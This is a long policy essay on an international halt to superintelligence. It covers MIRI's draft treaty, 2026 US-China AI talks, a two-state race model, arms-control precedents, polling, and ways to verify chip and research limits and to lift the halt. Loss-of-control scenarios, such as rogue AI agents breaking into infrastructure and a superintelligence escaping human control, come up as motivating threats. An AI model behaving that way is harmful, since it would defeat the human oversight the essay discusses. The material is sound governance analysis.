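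The promised safeguards also need more defence. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could check each other, so "unchecked power" is an exaggeration for those two. The phrase fits better from the viewpoint of Brazil or Nigeria, which would have no vote. Inside China, a one-party state would track its own researchers, and transparency would depend on that same state.

Ball's argument also depends on a different premise that is open to challenge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a superintelligence was fairly unlikely to become an enemy of humanity, and the interviewer suggested that this question predicts people's views on AI governance better than any other. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to another of Ball's essays, accuses him of refuting the claim that a superintelligence would be all-powerful, when it would only have to be better than people to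 defeat them. If Ball is right about the danger, the harm from a world authority would far outweigh its benefit, but if he is wrong, he still has to explain why a concentration of power would be worse than extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually frank about this conflict. They write that spreading AI widely, for instance through open models, would protect people against monopolies and abusive governments but might also unleash a superintelligence that nobody controls. They favor spreading it cautiously and preparing to change course if new evidence calls for it. A government could find it hard to change course once people had copied an open model.

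MIRI partly answers the question of where restrictions would stop, since it would leave small training runs and ordinary home computers alone. But governments could keep to that limit only as long as the ban on research held back progress in algorithms.

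## Would the United States, China and other states agree?

A halt would fail without the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies. MIRI's draft agreement would put their governments in charge of the halt. Many people who share some of MIRI's fears think neither government would ever sign such an agreement and regard the campaign for one as wasted effort.

### The charge that a treaty is unrealistic

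Dario Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, that stopping the development of powerful AI was untenable. If one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought AI was worth too much to those states for them to give it up, and that nobody had a way to enforce a deal. He held this view even though he warned that powerful AI could, in the worst case, end up "destroying all life on earth", a line the Labour peer Hunt quoted in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but those remedies do not include an international halt.

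Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states instead. A government might not try to build superintelligence because it would know that its rivals could sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

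The main attraction of this kind of deterrence is that it requires no signed agreement. But rivals must have a similar idea of which projects would provoke an attack, and Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war in such a world as high. Deterrence also depends on governments fearing a rival's superintelligence enough to risk a fight with a nuclear power, and governments that frightened might well prefer a treaty.

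Specialists on China doubt a treaty for more immediate reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the small results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan and McGuire are judging current politics, which could change within a few years, while Amodei's objection is about incentives that would outlast any particular government.

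### The reply from common interest

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he suggests that this shared interest in preventing it may be governments' surest basis for cooperation. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition.

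Browne recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. He says leading AI scientists have found no comparable reassurance and are warning of the opposite.

Hunt makes the same argument but concedes more, accepting that the major military powers have a clear incentive to use superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. He replies that the countries leading the race could lose control of their own military systems, which none of them wants. Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, expecting every government that understands the danger to join willingly.

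Advocates of a halt are right that states would share an interest in stopping a superintelligence that everyone knew to be uncontrollable. Without that certainty, whether states share this interest depends on how likely their leaders think a loss of control is.

### A two-state example

A small example makes the role of those beliefs clearer. The numbers are purely illustrative. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to halt:

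- A state that wins the race gets 10, and one that loses gets −5.
- If both halt, each gets 3.
- If anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both states 100. It is the same whether one state races or both do.

Suppose the other state halts. Racing then brings certain victory unless there is a catastrophe, so it is worth

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100 = 10 − 110p.

Halting is worth 3. Racing is therefore better only if 10 − 110p > 3, that is, if p is below 7/110, or about 6.4 per cent.

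If the other state races and both racers have equal chances of winning, joining the race is worth 2.5 − 102.5p on average, while halting alone is worth −5 − 95p. Racing is better by 7.5 × (1 − p), so it is the better choice unless catastrophe is certain. A state that halts alone gives up its chance of winning but faces the same danger.

Below 6.4 per cent, then, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both halted. A promise to halt is worth little in this situation, because each side gains by breaking it even if it expects the other to keep its word.

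Above 6.4 per cent, each state prefers to halt if it is sure the other will, and to race if it is sure the other won't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. A mutual halt can last without any punishment for cheats, but so can a mutual race. What matters is how confident each state is in the other. Comparing the average results of racing and halting gives the confidence a state needs before halting is the better choice:

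7.5 × (1 − p) ÷ (0.5 + 102.5p).

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Value of racing alone | Value if both race | Value of halting alone | Confidence needed that the other will halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −2.6 | −9.8 | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | −1 | −7.8 | −14.5 | 63% |
| 25% | −17.5 | −23.1 | −28.8 | 22% |
| 50% | −45 | −48.8 | −52.5 | 7% |

MIRI's estimate of the danger is far higher than the figure in the last row, where a leader needs hardly any trust in the rival. That explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect states to comply willingly. A leader who puts the danger at 10 per cent, as many experts do, has to think the rival is clearly more likely to halt than not. American and Chinese leaders have seldom trusted each other that much on military matters.

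The two states also have to share the belief. If one thinks the risk is 20 per cent and the other thinks it is 3 per cent, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, expecting this, will race too. Even two leaders who both fear the risk may race if each suspects the other of being a sceptic. Public statements about the danger, joint scientific assessments and visible sacrifices could therefore matter even if they bind nobody, because they show each side what the other believes.

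Penalties can partly replace belief in the risk as a reason to halt. At a risk of 3 per cent, racing alone has a payoff of 6.7, so if sanctions reduced that payoff by more than 3.7, a state would do better to halt when the other halts. The chip embargoes and threats of force in MIRI's draft are meant to do this, though they only work if other states detect the cheating.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. One racer may well be less dangerous than two, because it has more time to be careful. If the risk were 10 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two, a state whose rival kept racing would do better to halt (a payoff of −14.5) than to join the race (−18). This result is more encouraging than Amodei's account.

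The result also depends on the payoffs. If winning were worth 50 instead of 10, racing against a state that had halted would be the better choice as long as the risk of catastrophe was below about 31 per cent. If winning were still worth 10 but a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000, perhaps because a leader cared about future generations, that threshold would fall to 0.7 per cent. Nobody knows the right values, and Washington and Beijing might use different ones.

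Real states can also change their decisions. A race lasts years, and a state that catches the other cheating can resume racing, so joining a halt is less of a gamble than the example suggests. But more than two states are involved, and none acts as a single person. A company founder or a general may gain from a race that is bad for the country.

### What Washington says

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. The day before, he had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on social media, as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Roytburg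 (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted the speech with the visit Amodei and Sam Altman were making to the UN to ask for oversight.

In the example's terms, Trump puts the risk close to zero and the value of winning very high. A leader with those beliefs would race even against a rival he trusted completely, so better inspections alone would not persuade him.

He also thinks his country is ahead, which makes agreement harder. A state that gave itself an 80 per cent chance of winning would value a two-sided race at 7 − 107p. It would prefer that race to a mutual halt if the risk, p, was below about 3.7 per cent, and so would not regret the failure to cooperate. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" and has said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese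 models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump's tone had softened slightly by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the 19th, he said that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing. When asked what that meant, he said the two men had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. On the same trip he called AI "almost completely good" and again opposed any global regulation.

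He has about two years left in office, so a halt before 2029 would probably require him to change his mind. A later one would depend on a successor whose views nobody knows. Some influential Americans are becoming more worried. In a 22 November essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times more capable, and that society should not accept a handover to AI. Wang asked AI researchers to leave their "default path", a much weaker request than asking governments to sign a treaty.

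### What Beijing says, and the talks so far

Xi said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, and he urged international cooperation in developing it. In May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had called on China and the United States to work together on "the development and governance of AI", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. These statements are more favorable to international rules than anything Trump has said. But neither includes a proposal to stop or limit frontier development, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to object to domination by the leader. Xi's public remarks don't show whether he would accept a limit that froze the American lead in place or only wants access to American chips.

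The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to set up a dialogue, and negotiators first discussed AI in September, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the exchange, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive.

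A few days after Trump's UN speech, he and Xi formally established the dialogue in Washington and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, but the White House calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has told his government to write "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about systems that surpass humans.

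The White House said the next session would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the dialogue had not met again by 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. UDN gave the session's date as 27 November.

Both sides have described a modest agenda. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: grading AI risks,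 deciding which incidents the governments must report and how fast, and bringing more countries into the discussion. The account also wanted consequences for a side that failed to report.

The first topic is which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. According to the account, the two countries cannot coordinate until they agree on this. Agreeing would also teach each country something about how dangerous the other thinks AI is, which neither player in the example knows.

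The incident channel could also be used to warn the other government about a rogue AI agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that a rogue agent breaking into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A government can only give a warning if it knows about the incident, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Ordinary regulation of this kind would prepare the way for an international agreement. California already has such a rule, but the federal government does not. The companies that signed the White House accord promised on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)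 reports, but the accord is voluntary.

Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to involve humans in any major military decision that uses AI. According to VOA, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. In 2024 Xi and President Biden reached a similar understanding that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed for more than a year.

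Meanwhile, the competition over chips has grown worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes great personal warmth between the two presidents but no major breakthrough. Under MIRI's draft, the US would accept joint supervision of its own chips with China, whose access to advanced chips it is now trying to block.

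The talks resemble the start of the six-stage route that Scher and colleagues sketched, which includes secure channels between the two governments before any limit on training. But that route begins with a promise about cyberattacks, which Trump and Xi have not announced. The dialogue is good evidence that rivals will discuss accidents, but so far very weak evidence that they would consider a halt.

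### Other governments and the autonomous weapons talks

Many smaller states want to go further on AI than the United States and China do. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared on 21 September that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The next day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" and compared the situation with the Cold War, when rivals learned to manage a shared danger.

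Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, welcomed the declaration but asked for more practical measures. He wanted every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, stop work on recursive self-improvement, and bar from its market any company that did not comply. A government could do each of these without waiting for a treaty, though companies would fear exclusion only from a large market such as the European Union.

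Talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, show how hard it is to turn widespread support into binding rules. In November 2026, a weeklong UN conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules, and Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for this. Activists said most countries supported work towards a treaty, but accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Max Tegmark, the founder of FLI, complained that states had settled for discussing the problem "for the 14th year".

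Part of the difficulty was that the talks took place under a convention that works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement. Supporters of a landmine ban bypassed the same forum in the 1990s by writing the Ottawa Treaty among themselves, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty was still worthwhile because each country that gave up landmines made some people safer, but a ban on superintelligence would protect almost nobody without the two leading countries.

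The comparison is partly unfair to advocates of a halt, because an army expects an autonomous drone to kill its enemies, not its own population. The risk to the owner is small and the military gain is large, so states clearly face a prisoner's dilemma over such weapons. They might behave differently towards a technology that they thought could kill their own people too. But the American objections in Geneva came in the same month as Bessent's announcement about human control, which shows that a government can endorse a principle and still resist a binding text on the same subject.

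### What arms control suggests

Both those who expect states to agree to a halt and those who doubt it can cite the history of nuclear arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed to hand atomic energy to an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each feared that the other would exploit the time between the two steps. They never agreed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. An American proposal to freeze AI while American companies led would meet much the same suspicion.

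The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. People who hope that the new US-China incident channel will lead to a larger agreement can point to this sequence, but a hotline does not cause treaties, and fear after the crisis may have been the main reason the two sides agreed.

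Political hostility did not permanently prevent agreement either. Hunt cites a nuclear treaty, evidently the one Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" four years earlier. The two countries then destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors present. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

In all these agreements, though, the nuclear powers limited or gave up only part of an advantage, and kept enough weapons to deter one another. A halt on superintelligence would require the leading states to renounce what some of their leaders regard as a decisive advantage, before anyone has it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a closer match in timing, because it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. But countries gave up little by signing it, because orbital bombs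 could do little that missiles could not.

Biological weapons are perhaps the most instructive case. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme unilaterally in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for weapons that were hard to control. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972. This supports Browne's argument, since states did renounce a weapon that might harm its owner. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted this only in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system, and the two sides evidently never agreed on the value of such weapons.

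Hunt's other example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, does provide for inspections, and he notes that 98 per cent of the world's countries have ratified it. By the 1990s, when it was agreed, the major armies had decades of experience with chemical weapons and had mostly concluded that they could do without them. No government has comparable experience with superintelligence, and if MIRI is right, none will be able to gain that experience safely.

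Rival states have reached agreements repeatedly, sometimes at moments of great hostility. They usually did so once both governments saw the danger or the weapon in a similar way. The American and Chinese governments have not publicly reached a similar view of superintelligence.

### What voters say

FLI released a poll of 2,000 American adults on the day it launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin reports that 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent favoured the present course of unregulated development.

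With 2,000 respondents, chance error is only about two percentage points either way, and the wording matters far more. FLI sponsored the poll while campaigning for a prohibition, and the question closely followed the Statement's language. Few people would want a dangerous machine before scientists agree that it is safe. The statement that 64 per cent endorsed mentions no drawbacks, such as slower medical progress, government inspectors in laboratories, or the chance that China carries on. A poll about a treaty would have to mention at least the last of these.

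Tegmark cited the poll to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95 per cent are everyone who did not choose unregulated development. If each person could choose only one option, about 22 per cent of the sample chose neither unregulated development nor robust regulation, and some of them may have had no opinion.

These figures also don't measure how much people care. Someone can tell a pollster that superintelligence should wait and then vote entirely on prices or immigration. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are slightly better evidence, but a data centre affects nearby residents' electricity bills and the scenery around their homes, and many of those voters may never have thought about extinction.

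Intensity matters because the American constitution makes treaties difficult, requiring a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That is usually 67 votes, which neither party has held alone for decades. A president could instead make an executive agreement, but a successor could drop it, much as Trump dropped Biden's order on AI. China would know this when deciding whether to trust an American promise. American polls don't measure Chinese opinion, and Xi can sign or reject a treaty without having to win an election.

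## Could a halt be verified, and how would it end?

Each side in a halt would want to know where the other's AI chips are, what those chips are doing, and whether its researchers have stopped the forbidden work. The chips are the easiest to check on and the researchers the hardest. The two governments would also need a way to decide when the halt could end, but there is much less research on that.

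In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways of checking on chips. They assumed an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and wanted checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They also assumed that governments everywhere would be as determined to act as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On those assumptions, they judged that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, though they wrote that the "vast majority" of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Verification could be possible sooner because inspectors who can walk into a data centre can do without much of the technology.

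Scher and Thiergart both worked at MIRI when they wrote this, which may have made them more hopeful. But others also start from chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects the most severe political problems over AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A halt on training mostly avoids those problems, because large training runs happen in buildings.

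### Finding the chips

The simplest method could begin almost at once. Each country would declare its data centres and list its chips. Inspectors would visit, check the identifiers on a random sample and install cameras to make sure that no chips left. Sampling is powerful at a declared site. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, a check of 300 would reveal at least one gap with a probability of

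1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

It cannot reveal chips that nobody declared.

Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

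They think a quicker option would be to seal the AI chip in a box with a second, simpler processor. The second processor would report on the chip or restrict it, and the box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Technicians could fit such boxes to chips already in use. Each country would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design.

Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates of how long each method would take to prepare:

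| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Visits to count chips | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years |
| Sealed box with a second processor | 1 to 2 years, plus about a year to make and fit it |
| Equivalent security built into the AI chip | 3 to 5 years |

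These estimates date from November 2024, and two years later little of the equipment seems much closer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. The working paper is meant to draw criticism of the design before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory. If governments wanted a halt next year, they would have to rely mainly on human inspectors with simple tools such as cameras to verify it.

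### What the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart propose that data centre operators account for how they use their chips. Each site has a fixed number of chip-hours, and the operator shows how it used most of them. Inspectors then check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations would make this very demanding. An H100 that performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second gets through 1.8 × 10^18 in an hour, so a run at the ceiling takes

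10^24 ÷ (1.8 × 10^18) ≈ 560,000 chip-hours.

A low ceiling leaves a wider margin of safety but is harder to verify. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and its operator could reach the ceiling with about 0.6 per cent of them. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chip-hours, or more than 99.9 per cent at a data centre with 100,000 chips.

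Inspectors could test the operator's records by repeating part of a declared job in a data centre that both countries trust and checking whether the results match. No such data centre exists. The operator would also have to supply its code, which governments may come to guard as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train one large model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full exchange is 200 gigabytes, while a written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could serve users but could not efficiently train a model together. This would take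 only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see the code. The slow connections might prevent some permitted uses, such as working with video.

Even this method would need to be stricter to enforce MIRI's ceiling. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group of 128 could do it on its own in six months.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a different check, in which devices on every cable into a data centre would compute a short code, called a hash, from the data passing through. If anyone altered their record of the data, it would no longer match the hash. An auditor could later choose any stretch of traffic and have the operator send the original data to a secure facility for checking. This is meant to stop operators from smuggling out the results of secret work, and so make that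 work much less useful to them.

### Checking on people and ideas

A ban on research is harder to verify because ideas have no physical location. Scher (2026) catalogues 28 methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* but does not try to settle which research a treaty should ban. This is a serious gap because inspectors cannot look for banned research until somebody defines it.

Several of the methods are old and need no new technology. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family as well. Inspectors could hold interviews, as MIRI's draft provides, and could also work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.

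Whistleblowers may come forward too late. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme to Western governments in 1989, about 14 years after the treaty against such weapons took effect. A halt on AI could fail in much less time.

Another precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. MIRI's draft is weaker because either the United States or China could block such an inspection on its own territory.

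Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. A positive result is even less informative when few people are guilty. If 20 of 20,000 researchers worked on a secret project, a test that catches 80 per cent of liars but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people would flag 16 of the guilty and 1,998 of the innocent. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be guilty, so the test could at most suggest whom to investigate.

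Scher prefers automated checks for companies that declare themselves. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors never saw the company's trade secrets. The system would have to be good at spotting violations and hard to fool. Inspectors could also examine every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Someone who made a discovery on a small hidden cluster would then have trouble applying it on a large legal one.

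Small hidden clusters would almost certainly exist. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the algorithmic improvements he studied, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A ban might still work by discouraging people from attempting such research. Scher guesses that making it a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level, though he calls the figure speculative.

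A great deal depends on that guess. Suppose that progress shrank in proportion to effort. At 10 per cent of present effort, algorithms that now improve threefold a year would improve by a factor of

3^0.1 ≈ 1.12,

or about 12 per cent. A developer who obeyed MIRI's ceiling would then need more than fifty years to match Grok 4, instead of between five and six. In practice, progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the researchers who carried on might choose the most promising ideas.

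Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and they would become more dangerous as AI took over research. A secret project still needs human experts, who might report it. Once AI can do the work, the project needs only chips and a capable model, so far fewer people could report it. But governments could monitor AI systems much more intrusively than they could monitor people. Scher is "uncertain" about how easily countries could verify restrictions on research. His doubt carries some weight because he helped write the agreement that depends on those restrictions.

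In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives the group's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. An American one could probably divert a similar share.

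Half a per cent of the roughly 12 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025 is about 60,000 chips, which could pass MIRI's ceiling in about nine hours and repeat Grok 4's training in about six months. The group's estimate was made for its own scenario and may not fit MIRI's agreement. If the estimate is roughly right, inspectors could stop a state from racing openly but might not stop it from secretly building a model as large as today's.

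### The conditions for lifting a halt

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several tests for when that point has been reached but leave the details open. Alignment researchers should have spent years successfully solving problems, and there should be an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and there should be a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. Leaders could also add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

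The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires only broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in before a halt ends. MIRI's proposal also depends on experts agreeing, but it doesn't require public support. It asks for more evidence behind the experts' opinion, since a record of solved problems is harder to fake than agreement among experts. That record may be hard to build during a halt, when researchers could study only existing models and smaller new ones. And because MIRI's two-member council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place for its own reasons.

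Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives this subject its fullest treatment so far. He calls a test that loosens an agreement's limits a relaxation condition, and judges such conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition should track whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies or campaigners try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell when someone has met it.
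- **Sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind should have a plausible way out, or it may simply cheat.
- **Precedent:** states trust arrangements that have worked before.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His grades for the main options show that none does well on everything:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
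| None: the limits are permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety, judged by experts or tests | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leave the conditions for later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

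Past treaties offer little guidance on how a halt would end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and none contains a specific test that would end the whole treaty once met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, had no end date, but either side could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. The comparison is not quite fair, because advocates of a halt hope that superintelligence will become safe, while the negotiators of most of these treaties did not expect that of the thing they restricted.

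Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The conditions would need the member states' approval. If the states could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

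Finke based the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider bought enough chips and began to build, members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up. MIRI's draft requires a state to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters before leaving. Finke assumes that members could not reliably monitor or stop outsiders. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

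If the parties deadlock, the halt continues under MIRI's draft but lapses under Finke's, which is the biggest difference between the two plans. A government that wanted to resume building could accept Finke's terms, reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. But the possibility of a lapse also makes Finke's plan easier to join, and a cautious government that distrusted its rivals might prefer five certain years to an indefinite halt that nobody would sign.

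### When most experts approve

Suppose that 100 specialists assess a new alignment method ten years into a halt. Eighty-eight approve it and put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. The other twelve put it at 50 per cent, and they include the people who found the flaws in earlier methods. Most people would call 88 out of 100 a broad consensus. The average estimate of the risk, however, is

0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 50% ≈ 6.9%,

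which is uncomfortably close to the 10 per cent that MIRI calls intolerable. A head count favours lifting the halt, and the average favours keeping it.

Neither the Statement nor MIRI's draft settles which method to use. Requiring unanimity would let one specialist prolong the halt indefinitely, while a simple majority could override the people with the best record of spotting mistakes. Whoever chose the 100 specialists might also decide the outcome, since companies would want to include their own employees and opponents of AI would want to exclude those employees.

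Finke adds that governments may not accept the council's answer. A government might worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or tolerate more risk than the experts do. He therefore considers asking experts narrower questions, such as whether a system has passed a demanding test, because the 88 and the 12 could at least agree on that.

They could still disagree about whether the test was good enough. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but no one did so on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the trial to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The minority could reasonably say that a superintelligence would be smarter than any tester.

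Raising the limits in small steps would make the disagreement easier to tolerate. The majority's approval might be enough for a modest increase, after which both groups could see whose predictions were better. Finke also expects gradual increases. But MIRI claims that nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and if that is true, no step is certain to be survivable. A sensible rule would require more agreement as the steps went further beyond what people had tested.

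### The exit plan and the sudden jump

Critics of a long halt object that it would delay superintelligence without a plan for using the extra time. If Bostrom is right that researchers would learn fastest by studying the dangerous system itself, governments could face much the same danger decades later. Plan A is meant to avoid this by letting developers slowly build more capable systems under close supervision and use them for safety research.

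*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that useful safety work matters more than the number of years gained, and that a badly timed or badly run pause could make things worse, for example by using up political support. The writer estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50 per cent after ten years of a crude slowdown with harsh limits on computing and no exceptions for safety research, and 20 per cent without any slowdown.

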